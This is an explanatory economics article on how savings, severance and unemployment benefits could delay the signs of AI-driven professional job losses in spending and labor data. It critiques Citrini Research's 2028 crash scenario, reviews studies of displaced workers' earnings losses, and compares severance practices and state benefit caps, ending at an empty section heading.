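# How long savings and severance could hide AI job losses among professionals

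## The claim that savings can hide job losses

When a well-paid worker loses a job, the household's spending doesn't have to fall as fast as its income. Severance pay, unemployment benefits, a partner's salary and savings can replace the lost pay, sometimes for many months. Economists usually consider this a good thing because it spares families a sudden drop in living standards. In 2026 it also raised the worry that if artificial intelligence put large numbers of professionals out of work, these funds might keep the damage from showing up in consumer data until long after the layoffs.

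The worry reached a wide audience through *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay that Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, posted on the newsletter site Substack on February 22, 2026. The essay, which credits the idea to co-author Alap Shah, is written as a fictional memo from June 30, 2028 that looks back on a crash. Its preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction." In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 stock index has fallen 38% since October 2026. The cause is a feedback loop in which AI improves and companies lay off white-collar workers, then spend part of the saved wages on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so the companies that used to sell to them cut staff too.

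In Citrini's scenario, professionals who still have jobs in 2027 become afraid and save more. High earners draw on their savings to keep up "the appearance of normalcy for two or three quarters," and the trouble shows up in official data only after everyone living through it already knows. Then first-time claims for unemployment benefits jump to 487,000, the highest since April 2020, and the S&P 500 falls 6% over the following week. Citrini says that factory workers stop spending the week after a layoff, while white-collar workers can keep spending for a few months, so the drop in spending comes later and is deeper. The drop also matters more because, by Citrini's figures, the top tenth of earners account for over half of all consumer spending.

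The passage confuses a delay in the fall in spending with a delay in the count of layoffs, which have different causes. It uses savings to explain why job losses stay hidden, but the figure that finally reveals them is a count of benefit claims, and a worker with large savings can file for benefits as early as anyone else. In Citrini's chronology, the economy had also already shrunk for two quarters by the second quarter of 2027, before the claims figure came out.

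Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, already had a large following as the top finance writer on Substack (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*). On the Monday after Citrini published the essay, shares in several companies it named fell sharply, and IBM lost 13% (Small, 2026, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*). American Express fell 7.2% and Capital One 8.8%, which Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* attributed to fears that AI could slow spending by high earners. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was perhaps the first market dip that a self-published work of fiction had helped to cause.

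The fall had other possible causes, though. President Trump had raised his newest tariffs that weekend, and CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) gave tariffs and AI equal weight. Well before the essay appeared, investors had also been selling shares in companies they thought AI would hurt. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) described a 1.6% fall in the S&P 500 on February 12. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, likened the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which alarmed a public already on edge from depression and the approach of war. Krugman pointed out that the essay contained no news, but was clever and reached investors when they were uneasy. He also rejected its macroeconomics, as did the trading firm Citadel Securities in a reply summarized in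 *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The market's reaction is good evidence that investors were nervous in February 2026, but very weak evidence that savings can hide job losses.

### Three kinds of masking

Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer cut or closed the position, not because of anything the worker did. A professional is a worker in a managerial, professional or technical occupation. This excludes clerical and sales staff, who are also white-collar but have different pay. Masking means that displacements have happened but do not yet show in a given statistic. The term is of little use unless the statistic is specified, and at least three are relevant here.

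Savings and severance can keep a job loss from showing up in a household's spending. Suppose a software manager loses her job in March with two months of severance and $50,000 in the bank. In May she pays the same mortgage and eats in the same restaurants, so her card statement looks like the one from the May before. Her bank account would still show the job loss, because the salary deposits have stopped.

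Another is national consumer spending. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Number of people seeking unemployment aid ticks higher yet still low historically* that consumer spending was "resilient" in mid-November 2026, that the economy had grown at a 3.4% annual rate in the third quarter, and that AI had so far brought no pickup in layoffs. The simplest explanation of healthy total spending is that few people lost their jobs. But the total could be the same if many had lost their jobs and were living on savings, or even if displaced households had cut back severely, provided that the far larger number of other households spent a little more.

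Layoffs can also be missing from labor statistics for reasons unrelated to savings. The clearest case is the Trump administration's offer in early 2025 to let federal employees resign with pay and benefits through September, which at least 75,000 accepted. Connecticut Public (2025) noted that the official count of federal job losses, 59,000 between January and May, left out people on paid leave or severance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which surveys employers each month, counts such people as employed, according to a note in the BLS report *The Employment Situation* (2025). In September the survey still showed federal employment down by only 97,000 from its January peak. BLS reported that federal employment then fell by 179,000 in October, to its lowest level since July 2014, as some of those who had taken the offer left the payroll. The news service MNI had predicted in February,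 in *US: Tracking Government-Related Headcount Reductions*, that the program would not directly affect payroll figures or jobless claims until the October report.

Those employees resigned, so they do not count as displaced. But the same counting rule applies to a laid-off engineer whose employer keeps paying severance every month. By the spring of 2026, technology companies had announced a run of layoffs that they linked to AI, yet weekly jobless claims had stayed below 230,000 all year. Allwork.Space's *U.S. Jobless Claims Remain Below Stress Levels Despite AI Layoffs* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that economists suspected generous severance was the reason, but it offered no data on what the workers had received. Many people also never apply for unemployment benefits. Munis (2026), in *AI layoffs are coming*, put the share at nearly 75%.

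The question is still open. ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) quoted one economist's warning that the number was "difficult to trust" so close to Thanksgiving. A day later, Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reported an unemployment rate of 4%, a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, and a 71% rise in announced job cuts from October. Procter & Gamble and Allstate were among the employers announcing cuts, and both had at least hinted at AI as a reason. Announced cuts were still running well below their 2025 level. Low claims most naturally mean few layoffs, and the view that they mean hidden layoffs needs further evidence.

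### Five premises

Citrini gives the savings passage only a few lines, but the claim that readers take from it stretches from a family's bank balance to a decision in Washington. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Displaced professionals lose much of their income, and for a long time.
2. They hold resources worth several months of their usual spending.
3. They use those resources to keep their spending level.
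4. National data therefore look healthy while the job losses mount.
5. Policymakers wait for those data before they act.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Researchers measure the size and length of the income loss by estimating earnings loss, the gap between what a displaced worker earns and what the same worker would have earned without losing the job. Nobody can observe what the worker would have earned, so researchers estimate it with an event study, which compares displaced workers with similar workers who kept their jobs, month by month or year by year before and after the layoff.

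A household that loses a job can draw on replacement income and liquid assets. Replacement income is the notice pay, severance and unemployment insurance (UI) that replace wages after a job ends. UI is a government benefit that is capped in amount and limited in time. Liquid assets are cash, bank deposits and securities that a household can spend within days without a large cost. Replacement income and liquid assets together determine a household's months of cover, the number of months it can keep its spending at a stated level before its liquid assets run out. A house or a retirement account may make a family rich without adding to its months of cover.

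Economists use the term consumption smoothing for saving, drawing down savings or borrowing to keep spending steadier than income. Hand-to-mouth households do very little of it and spend roughly what comes in each month. A couple with two good salaries can live hand to mouth if their wealth is tied up in a house with a heavy mortgage.

Any of the five can hold while others fail. A professional with almost nothing in the bank might suffer a deep and lasting earnings loss, and spending would then drop within weeks. Another might have a year's worth of deposits but refuse to spend them for fear of a long job search. Spending can also hold up without savings. According to research described in the University of Michigan's *U-M Economist Matthew D. Shapiro Details the Impacts of Government Shutdown*, workers whose pay stopped during the 2013 federal government shutdown put off mortgage and credit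 card payments. Those with the least cash found it hardest to keep their spending steady.

National spending may not follow the spending of displaced households. Even if every displaced worker kept spending as before, national spending could weaken because colleagues who still have jobs start saving more for fear of losing income. This is called precautionary saving, and it occurs in Citrini's scenario, where employed professionals spend less while displaced high earners keep up appearances. If that came first, consumer data would give an early warning of job losses. Displaced households could also cut back at once without visibly affecting national spending, because there are too few of them.

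Policy can also be slow when job losses are visible. In Citrini's memo, unemployment has passed 10% by June 2028, about three quarters after a jobless claims figure exposed the losses, and politicians are still arguing over a transfer program for displaced workers. Hidden job losses cannot explain that part of the delay. A government could also act early, based on layoff notices or company announcements, while spending still looked fine.

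### A gap in income and a lasting fall

How well savings can hide a job loss depends heavily on whether the worker's income fully recovers. Savings can cover spending during a temporary loss of income, but if income falls permanently, they can only delay spending cuts.

One of Citrini's invented characters is a senior product manager who loses her $180,000-a-year job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber at $45,000 a year. If she had $180,000 in liquid assets and kept spending her whole former salary of $15,000 a month, the search would use up $90,000 of her savings, ignoring taxes, severance, benefits and interest. If she then found a job at her old salary, she could rebuild her savings over ten years by putting aside $750 a month, or 5% of her pay, with little change to her way of life.

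At $45,000 a year, however, she earns $3,750 a month and is $11,250 short. Her remaining $90,000 covers the gap for another eight months. Her card statements would look normal until the money runs out fourteen months after the layoff, when she has to cut her spending by three quarters all at once.

Suppose instead that she had known on the first day how things would turn out, with twenty years of work still ahead of her. Spread evenly over those years, her savings and future earnings come to a little over $4,400 a month. A careful planner would have cut her spending by about 70% in the first month, so her savings would not have hidden the job loss. Her bank balance and the layoff are the same in both cases, and only her belief about the future differs.

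This is the reasoning behind the permanent income hypothesis, which Milton Friedman set out in the 1950s. It holds that people base their spending on what they expect to earn over the long run and use savings to cover temporary drops in income. But it also implies that the longer and deeper the earnings loss, the more reason people have to cut spending immediately, which leaves less for savings to hide. Spending would stay level through a permanent loss only if workers mistook it for a temporary one or didn't plan ahead. That mistake is easy to imagine, since a professional who has always found work quickly has little reason to expect otherwise in the first month of a search.

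A layoff can raise a household's spending for a time if it comes with severance. In *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*, Gerard and Naritomi followed Brazilian workers who received severance as a lump sum when they were laid off. Workers who planned ahead would have saved most of the money, but these workers raised their spending by 35% at the layoff, despite a long-term loss of 14%. Their spending was also highly sensitive to cash on hand. A model of workers who give too much weight to the present can account for the pattern. The study doesn't show whether well-paid Americans would behave the same way.

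Unemployment insurance (UI), like savings, can replace lost wages only for a time. Most US states pay it for no more than 26 weeks, which suits workers between similar jobs. In Citrini's scenario, the government keeps paying benefits meant to support people until they return to work, but many recipients will never again earn close to their old wage.

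## How much displaced professionals lose, and for how long

Citrini's fictional product manager ends up on a quarter of her old salary. Economists who tracked real displaced workers through payroll and tax records found much smaller losses on average, though some workers fare about as badly as she does. In the main US studies, people who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs were still earning 10% to 25% less five to twenty years later than they would have otherwise. Researchers disagree about whether professionals lose more or less than that, and about whether the average describes a typical worker.

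### How researchers estimate the loss

Suppose an accountant earned $100,000 in the year before a layoff and earns $90,000 three years after it, while the pay of similar accountants who kept their jobs rose from $100,000 to $108,000. Her pay has fallen by 10%, but her earnings loss is measured against their current pay, so it is $18,000 a year, or 18% of her old salary. An event study makes this comparison for thousands of workers.

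Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, did so with US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Slightly simplified, their equation is:

earnings(i, t) = a(i) + g(t) + b · age(i, t) + Σ d(k) · D(k, i, t) + error

a(i) stands for everything permanent about worker i, such as talent, and g(t) for whatever happened to pay in general in year t. D(k, i, t) equals 1 if year t is worker i's kth year before or after the layoff, and 0 otherwise. Each d(k) is the average earnings loss in that year. Workers who kept their jobs have D = 0 throughout, and their pay shows what the displaced workers would have earned. Davis and von Wachter estimated d(k) from six years before the layoff to twenty years after it. Their full equation also lets the pay of high and low earners grow at different rates.

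Payroll records show that a worker left a firm, but not why. Someone who quit for a better job looks the same as someone whose position the firm cut. A firm that lets one person go may also be dismissing a poor performer whose pay would have stagnated anyway. Researchers therefore concentrate on firms that shrink sharply. Davis and von Wachter defined a mass layoff as a firm with at least 50 employees losing 30% to 99% of them over two years and not recovering the year after. The 99% ceiling excluded firms that disappeared from the records only because their identification number changed. The displaced workers had at least three years with the firm. The comparison workers met the same conditions and stayed with their employers that year and for the next two.

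When researchers add people who quit, or who lost jobs at healthier firms, to the comparison group, the estimated losses fall by about a quarter. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, the study most later work builds on, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) looked separately at workers who left firms that were not shrinking much. Their earnings fell only half as far as those of mass-layoff workers and recovered within three to five years. Many of them left by choice, so the group is a poor measure of displacement. But the standard estimates would leave out the former staff of a company that used AI to shrink a department by 5%, because that wouldn't count as a mass layoff.

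The estimated loss also depends on which earlier earnings it is measured against. Jacobson and colleagues found that workers' earnings began to fall about three years before the layoff, and that temporary layoffs became more common in the last two. If they had measured the loss against earnings in the final year alone, their estimate would have been nearly 50% smaller.

Estimates of displaced workers' lost earnings depend on whether researchers count people without earnings as zeros or leave them out. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) reports a loss of 49% in the first full quarter after the layoff with the zeros and about 42% without them. Even the larger figure covers only people who earned something in Washington State every calendar year. Jacobson and colleagues applied a similar rule in Pennsylvania, where about a fifth of the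 long-serving workers who left their firms never had earnings in the state again. Some of them had retired, moved away or started businesses, so counting them all as zeros would overstate the loss. Davis and von Wachter kept the zeros and used national records, so they did not mistake a move to another state for a loss of all earnings. People with no earnings matter most to the question of savings, because they draw down their deposits fastest.

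### Average losses in the United States

Jacobson and colleagues used earnings records for 5% of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workforce from 1974 through 1986. Everyone in their sample had worked for the same employer since at least 1974, so those who left in the 1980s had six or more years of service. Six years after a mass layoff, the workers who lost their jobs earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, which was 25% of their earlier pay. Their earnings recovered little after the third year. Western Pennsylvania was in a deep slump at the time, with the steel industry in decline, but the researchers estimated that the long-term loss would still have been about 70% as large in a labor market as strong as Philadelphia's.

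Davis and von Wachter's national figures are lower in the long run. Men aged 50 or younger who were displaced in a recession lost 39% of their earlier pay in the first year, and those displaced in an expansion lost 25%. Ten to twenty years later, the loss was still 15% to 20% for the first group and about 10% for the second.

To put the whole loss in one number, they added up the shortfalls over twenty years and discounted later ones at 5% a year, so that $10,000 lost in the eleventh year counts as about $6,100. The total came to 1.7 years of earlier pay for men and 1.5 for women. It depended heavily on how many other people were out of work at the time:

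| US unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Average loss over 20 years, in years of earlier pay | Share of the earnings the worker would otherwise have had |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

Neither study shows whether people earned less because they worked fewer hours or because each hour paid less. Washington State requires employers to report hours as well as pay, and Lachowska and colleagues used the state's records to separate the two. They compared 2,690 workers who lost their jobs between 2008 and 2010, after at least six years with one employer, with 13,290 who kept theirs. Everyone in both groups had claimed unemployment benefits at some point. Five years after the layoff, the displaced workers earned 16% less than the others. Nearly all of the loss in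 the first year came from working fewer hours, but by the fifth year about 70% came from lower hourly pay.

More than half of the drop in hourly wages came from losing a good match between a particular worker and a particular employer. For example, a project manager who knows one company's systems, clients and politics may be worth more there than at any other firm, even one with higher salaries. Moving from higher-paying to lower-paying employers accounted for only 17% of the drop, and 70% of the displaced workers went to firms that generally paid as well as their old one or better.

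A household's savings therefore have to cover a large gap during the search and then a smaller one that can last for the rest of a career. In the example above, Citrini's product manager had $90,000 left after six months of searching, and with her Uber earnings it lasted another eight months. If she had instead found a job paying 16% less than her old $180,000, the average loss, she would have been $2,400 a month short, and the same money could have hidden the loss for just over three years.

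### Graduates and high earners

The studies so far mix all kinds of workers. In the Washington sample, 58% had no education beyond high school. Researchers rarely study professionals separately, so the evidence about them comes from studies that sort workers by education or previous pay. Both are rough ways to identify professionals, since many graduates are not professionals and some high earners have no degree.

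In the Chicago Fed's *The High and Lasting Costs of Job Displacement* (2024), Kristin Butcher and Ariel Gelrud Shiro followed people aged 25 to 55 who lost jobs between 1989 and 2019, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. All had worked full time for their employer for at least two years. Their earnings fell by about 60% in the first year, and the fall was slightly smaller for graduates. Ten years later, workers with a bachelor's degree earned 36% less than graduates who had not lost a job, while the gap for workers without a degree was 18%. Workers without a degree were 67% more likely than graduates to lose a job in any given year.

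A 36% gap includes missed raises, so it is larger than the actual fall in pay. Graduates who keep their jobs usually get raises for many years. If their pay grows by 3% a year after inflation, a graduate on $100,000 reaches about $134,000 in ten years. A displaced colleague who is 36% behind then earns $86,000, which is 14% below the old salary. Her loss is large, but her household can stay close to its old standard of living with fairly modest cuts. It may not manage this if it had already taken on spending that relied on future raises, such as a large mortgage.

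By contrast, *Job Displacement Scars over the Earnings Distribution* (Leenders, 2023) found in German payroll data that workers who earned more before a mass layoff or closure lost a smaller share of their earnings afterwards, mainly because they started new jobs sooner. More than 70% of displaced workers near the top of the earnings distribution started a new job within 30 days, against about 20% near the bottom. Among workers who spent time out of work, high earners had far less of an advantage. Leenders suggests that well-paid people find jobs quickly through former colleagues and so keep most of their standing, but had no direct evidence on how they found those jobs.

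In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) also found smaller losses among more educated workers. Over the five years after a plant closed, German workers with a university degree lost 0.8 years of pay on average. Those with an apprenticeship lost 1.2 years, and those with neither lost 1.9.

Some of this disagreement is about timing. The German figures on education stop after five years, while the American gap between graduates and others is most striking in the tenth. Displaced graduates could find work sooner, lose less at first and still fall behind later as their former peers keep getting promoted. The Chicago Fed figures fit that pattern, since graduates have a smaller initial drop than other workers but a larger gap by the end.

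Hanushek and colleagues cite research finding that losses tend to be smaller in countries with more generous welfare states. German social security records cap earnings, so they had to estimate the pay of roughly the top 10% of workers, a group that includes many professionals. The American figure comes from a household survey, which probably includes far fewer displaced graduates than the German records. The evidence is too weak to treat 36% as the standard loss for a professional. It better supports the view that professionals lose less than other workers in the first few years, with a real possibility that their losses last longer.

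### The minority behind the average

An ordinary event study estimates only the average loss for a group, so it can't show how losses vary from person to person. Hanushek and colleagues built a separate comparison for each of 15,500 workers who lost their jobs when West German plants closed between 2000 and 2005. The workers were between 21 and 55 and had spent at least two years at a plant with 50 or more employees.

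For each displaced worker, the researchers looked for people of the same sex, education, industry and detailed occupation who were still employed, and kept the 20 whose earnings over the previous five years were closest to the worker's. They combined these people into a weighted average, called a synthetic control, with weights chosen to match the worker's age, firm size and pay history as closely as possible. The worker's loss is the gap between the synthetic control's earnings and the worker's actual earnings.

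One of the firms that closed was a heating and air-conditioning company with 30 such workers. By the third year they were earning 38% less on average. But only about a third of them had seen their earnings fall sharply and immediately, and many had lost almost nothing.

Across all the closures, the average worker lost 1.26 years of pay over five years. The most common loss was 0.28 years of pay, or about three months. Nearly a quarter of the workers earned more than their synthetic controls. Hanushek and colleagues conclude that a few catastrophic losses drive the average loss and that "most recover quickly."

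Their own results by decile make that last claim look too strong. In the six deciles with the largest losses, average earnings did not return to the expected path within five years. The most common loss is also different from the median loss, and if six workers in ten are still behind after five years, the median worker is too. It's safer to say that most workers lose much less than the average, but a majority still have lasting losses. Davis and von Wachter cite American studies in which the median worker's loss was about as large as the average and more persistent, so the German pattern may not fully apply to the United States.

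A worker's earnings also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to a layoff, which could make losses look more varied than they are. In one of several tests for this by Hanushek and colleagues, observable characteristics such as education, age, occupation and employer explained about 70% of the variation in the synthetic controls' earnings, so the controls were not just noise. The same characteristics explained only 17% of the variation in losses.

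Two engineers of the same age, laid off on the same day from the same firm, can end up in very different positions, and little known about them beforehand would have shown which one would struggle. The researchers matched 855 pairs of similar workers, each with one from the quarter with the smallest losses and one from the quarter with the largest. The workers with small losses changed employer, and often industry and occupation, almost at once and then stayed put, while those with large losses started late and kept changing jobs for years. This doesn't prove that moving fast caused the recovery, since a good offer makes it easy to move fast. People who can't tell on the first day which group they're in could easily mistake a lasting loss for a temporary one.

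Any estimate that applies the average loss to everyone will also get the timing wrong. Suppose eight displaced workers each spend $8,000 a month, equal to their old salary, and have $40,000 in liquid assets and no benefits or other income. If all eight return to work on 25% less pay, each is $2,000 a month short and their savings last twenty months. If six return on full pay and two have no income, the average loss is still 25%, but the two run out of savings after five months and the other six never need theirs. The group's total spending falls by a quarter in both cases, but after five months in the second case instead of twenty. An estimate based on the average therefore overstates how long savings can hide job losses.

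### How long people search

A household goes without any salary for as long as the job search lasts. The search can be very short for high earners, as Leenders found in Germany, but very long in a bad labor market. Davis and von Wachter cite a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of people who lost jobs between 2007 and 2009 that they had held for at least three years. In January 2010, only 49% of them were working. Of those working, 36% earned at least 20% less than before.

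The German closures show the same split. Among the quarter of workers with the smallest losses, nearly 75% had full-time jobs within a year. Among the quarter with the largest losses, 30% to 40% had no work in each of the first four years, and 25% still had none in the fifth. Searches of that length outlast almost any severance package. Those who did find work earned about 60% less than their synthetic controls, which is close to what happens to Citrini's product manager. Her story fairly represents only the worst-hit quarter of workers in that study.

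Workers who lose their jobs to new technology seem to search longer for work than other displaced workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*, summarized a note that the Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published on April 6, 2026. Mei and Rindels used surveys that have followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most, and compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with people who lost jobs in steadier ones.

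The workers displaced by technology took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and about three weeks longer still in a recession. Their loss of pay in the new job, after inflation, was more than 3% larger than that of other displaced workers. Over the following ten years, their earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. The economists attributed the losses to moves into more routine work, since the technology that eliminated the old jobs had also made the workers' skills less valuable elsewhere.

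An extra month without pay matters a lot to a household living on savings. The single worker above, who spends $8,000 a month and has $40,000 in the bank, would use up a fifth of that money.

### If AI shrinks a whole occupation

Most of the evidence comes from firms that failed while others in the same line of work kept hiring. An accountant whose employer closed could apply to those other firms. If AI led many employers to cut accountants at the same time, many of the firms they applied to would be cutting too.

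The best argument for relying on the past is that it already includes technological shocks. Goldman's sample covers four decades of occupations in decline, and the extra damage was real but moderate. Lichtenberg reports that young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other workers displaced by technology, because they changed occupations more easily. Similarly, among the German workers who recovered best, more than 60% changed industry and about 40% changed occupation immediately after the closure. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Impact the Labor Market*, the economist Joseph Briggs estimated that the United States creates around 30 million jobs a year and expected new work to absorb displaced workers in the long run.

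But the young graduates in Goldman's data escaped by moving up into more analytical jobs that the technology of the time made more valuable. AI can do a good deal of analytical work itself, so the number of those jobs may be shrinking too. Finding a job eventually also doesn't help a household that has to pay its mortgage next spring.

Displaced workers who leave their field altogether also lose more than the average suggests. In Pennsylvania, displaced manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job were earning about 18% to 20% less than expected six years later, whether or not they stayed in the same narrow industry. Those who left manufacturing were earning 38% less. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern for workers from other sectors, although few of them changed sectors and the estimate is imprecise. The people who had to leave may have had the weakest job offers,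 so changing sectors may not explain the whole difference. Still, if an entire occupation shrank, more people would have to leave their field.

High earners in Leenders's data lost less mainly because they got job offers quickly. In an AI shock, those offers could also become scarce, because former colleagues would have fewer vacancies to pass on. This seems the strongest reason to doubt that professionals would do as well then as they have in ordinary layoffs.

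An event study would also understate the damage in a shrinking occupation, because it treats workers who kept their jobs as unaffected when their pay would suffer too. Jacobson and colleagues saw a small version of this when they compared displaced workers with people who had stayed at the same troubled firms. The estimated loss shrank by about 20%, from $1,500 to $1,200 a quarter, because the people who stayed had also fallen behind.

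How much this matters depends on how many people are affected and how quickly. Briggs has since raised Goldman's estimate of how many workers AI will displace to 9% of the workforce, or 15 million people, according to the Miami Herald. That is about as many as the 15.4 million who lost jobs in 2007–09. Over ten years, the period Goldman used for its earlier estimate of 6% to 7%, about 1.5 million people would be displaced each year, compared with more than 5 million a year in that recession. At that pace, AI layoffs would add to normal job turnover, and past losses would be a reasonable guide. If the layoffs happened within two or three years, they would push up unemployment, and workers would face the losses shown in the bottom rows of the table above.

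Early experience with AI may be a poor guide to which of these will happen. The occupations most exposed to AI were short of workers when companies began to adopt it, and Goldman warned in a note quoted by the Miami Herald (2026) that this shortage had mostly ended. Marketplace still reported an unemployment rate of only 4% in late 2026. In Davis and von Wachter's data, workers displaced when unemployment was below 5% lost about one year of pay over the following two decades. Citrini's 2028 scenario has unemployment above 10%, for which the closest historical figure is a loss of nearly three years of pay.

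## Notice pay, severance and unemployment benefits

A professional's pay can continue for weeks or months after the employer decides to cut the job. If the employer gives notice, the salary is paid until the notice period ends. Severance may follow, and then unemployment insurance. Notice pay and severance are usually worth far more to a high earner than unemployment insurance, but US law guarantees little notice or severance. All three also affect when a layoff appears in official statistics.

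### Notice

The main federal rule is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires employers planning a plant closing or mass layoff to tell the affected workers and the state 60 days ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. The U.S. Department of Labor says the act generally covers employers with 100 or more employees, not counting recent hires or people who work under 20 hours a week. Managers and salaried staff have the same right to notice as hourly workers. Ordinary government agencies don't have to comply, and private employers can be exempt when unforeseeable events force the layoff.

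Many professional layoffs are too small to require federal notice. Under the WARN Act, a mass layoff must affect at least 500 people at one site within 30 days, or at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the site's staff. A company that used AI to cut 40 accountants from a headquarters of 2,000 would owe them no federal notice.

An employer that breaks the rule owes back pay and benefits for up to 60 days, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)*. It can therefore send people home at once and pay them for the 60 days at little extra cost. Sixty days' pay is about $30,000 for someone earning $180,000 a year. New York requires 90 days' notice from private businesses that have more than 50 employees and lay off at least 25, according to Thomson Reuters.

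### Severance

No federal law requires private employers to pay severance, as Moneywise points out. Maine and New Jersey do require it when a facility closes, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. In a mass layoff or closure, New Jersey employers owe a week's pay for each full year of service, plus four weeks' pay if they fail to give 90 days' notice. In most other states, severance depends on the employer.

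The best figures on who gets severance come from BLS surveys run between 1980 and 2000, which Parsons (2017) compiled in *Voluntary Employer-Provided Severance Pay*. In 2000, severance plans covered 50% of professionals and managers at workplaces with 100 or more employees, but 19% at smaller ones. They covered 23% of all workers. In 1997, two thirds of professionals at larger workplaces in goods-producing industries had a plan, compared with 40% in services, the sector that includes banks, consultancies and most software firms.

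Newer surveys come mostly from firms that sell services to personnel departments, and their samples are not random. In one that HR Dive reported, 58% of business leaders said all of their laid-off workers would get severance, and 35% said only some would. Of those paying it, 43% planned to give two weeks' pay or less. Laid-off workers reported worse treatment in a survey covered by CPA Practice Advisor's *'Loyalty Tax'*, in which 45% had received no severance after five or more years with their employer. Neither survey separates out professionals. It is still a fair guess that half of professionals at large employers get severance, and a much smaller share at small ones.

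Where a plan exists, the usual formula is simple:

severance = k × weekly pay × years of service, up to a maximum

Parsons found that American severance plans most often gave a week's pay for each year of service, while a minority of employers gave two weeks. Laws in other rich countries mostly require between half a week and a week and a half per year. American plans are therefore about as generous as mandatory ones abroad, but they cover far fewer people.

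Pave, a company that sells pay data, surveyed more than 200 employers and found that the most common way to calculate severance now combines job level with length of service. In Pave's example, an experienced specialist gets four weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. Half of the companies cap severance, at a median of 26 weeks for public companies and 12 weeks for private ones.

Severance varies widely with the formula used. Suppose Citrini's product manager, on $180,000, had been with her company for five years. She would receive five weeks' pay, or $17,300, at one week per year of service. She would receive fourteen weeks' pay, or $48,500, under Pave's example, unless a 12-week maximum cut it to $41,500. Employers typically withhold 22% of severance for federal income tax and 7.65% for Social Security and Medicare, which would leave her about $34,000 of the $48,500 before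 any state tax.

Parsons describes severance as insurance that pays according to a worker's expected loss, because an employer can't observe what happens to people after they leave. Longer-serving workers tend to lose more, so they get more. But workers with the same pay and service receive the same package however long they search, so a payment that is a bonus for someone who finds a job quickly may run out long before another worker finds one.

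Some technology companies pay much more than the formula implies. In May 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare cut about 1,100 jobs. In *Building for the future*, its founders promised departing staff the equivalent of full base pay through the end of the year, nearly eight months. NDTV's *Cloudflare Founders Say Work Has "Fundamentally Changed" As Layoffs Hit 1,100+ Employees* adds that US staff kept their health coverage for the same period, and that the company expected costs of $140 million to $150 million, mainly for severance and benefits, or around $130,000 a person. The founders said they meant to exceed what other companies had done, so the package is a poor guide to what laid-off professionals usually get. Someone who received it could keep spending normally until the end of 2026 without using any savings.

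### Unemployment insurance

States set their own unemployment benefits. Most aim to replace about half of a worker's former weekly wage, but they cap the weekly payment, so high earners get far less than half. The table applies the rules in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026) to two workers with steady pay and no dependants. One earned $50,000 a year ($962 a week) and the other earned $180,000 ($3,462 a week).

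| State | Weekly maximum | Longest duration | Share of pay replaced on $50,000 | Share of pay replaced on $180,000 | Most the $180,000 worker can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | $1,152 | 26 weeks | 50% | 33% | $29,952 |
| Massachusetts | $1,105 | 30 weeks | 50% | 32% | $33,150 |
| New York | $869 | 26 weeks | 50% | 25% | $22,594 |
| Texas | $605 | 26 weeks | 52% | 17% | $15,730 |
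| California | $450 | 26 weeks | 47% | 13% | $11,700 |
| Florida | $275 | 12 weeks | 29% | 8% | $3,300 |

In California, anyone earning more than about $47,000 gets the maximum benefit of $450 a week. In New York the threshold is about $90,000. New York's maximum was $504 until the state raised it in October 2025. The lawyers Gusmano, Piccigallo and Ng reported in *New York State Drastically Increases the Maximum Weekly Unemployment Insurance Benefit* that 27% of recipients would get the new maximum. For someone earning $180,000, the increase raised benefits from 15% to 25% of pay.

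Massachusetts is the only state that pays unemployment benefits for more than 26 weeks, and it does so only while unemployment in at least one of its metropolitan areas is above 5.1%, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* A federal-state program can add weeks when unemployment is high, but no state met the conditions at the time of that report.

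Suppose both workers live in California, spend their whole salary and have two months' pay in the bank. Without benefits, each runs out of money after two months. The benefit of $1,950 a month covers nearly half the spending of the worker earning $50,000, so her savings last about seven and a half weeks longer. It covers 13% of the spending of the worker earning $180,000, so her savings last nine days longer. Even Washington's maximum, the highest weekly figure in the table, would extend her savings by only a month compared with no benefits.

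### How severance can delay a claim

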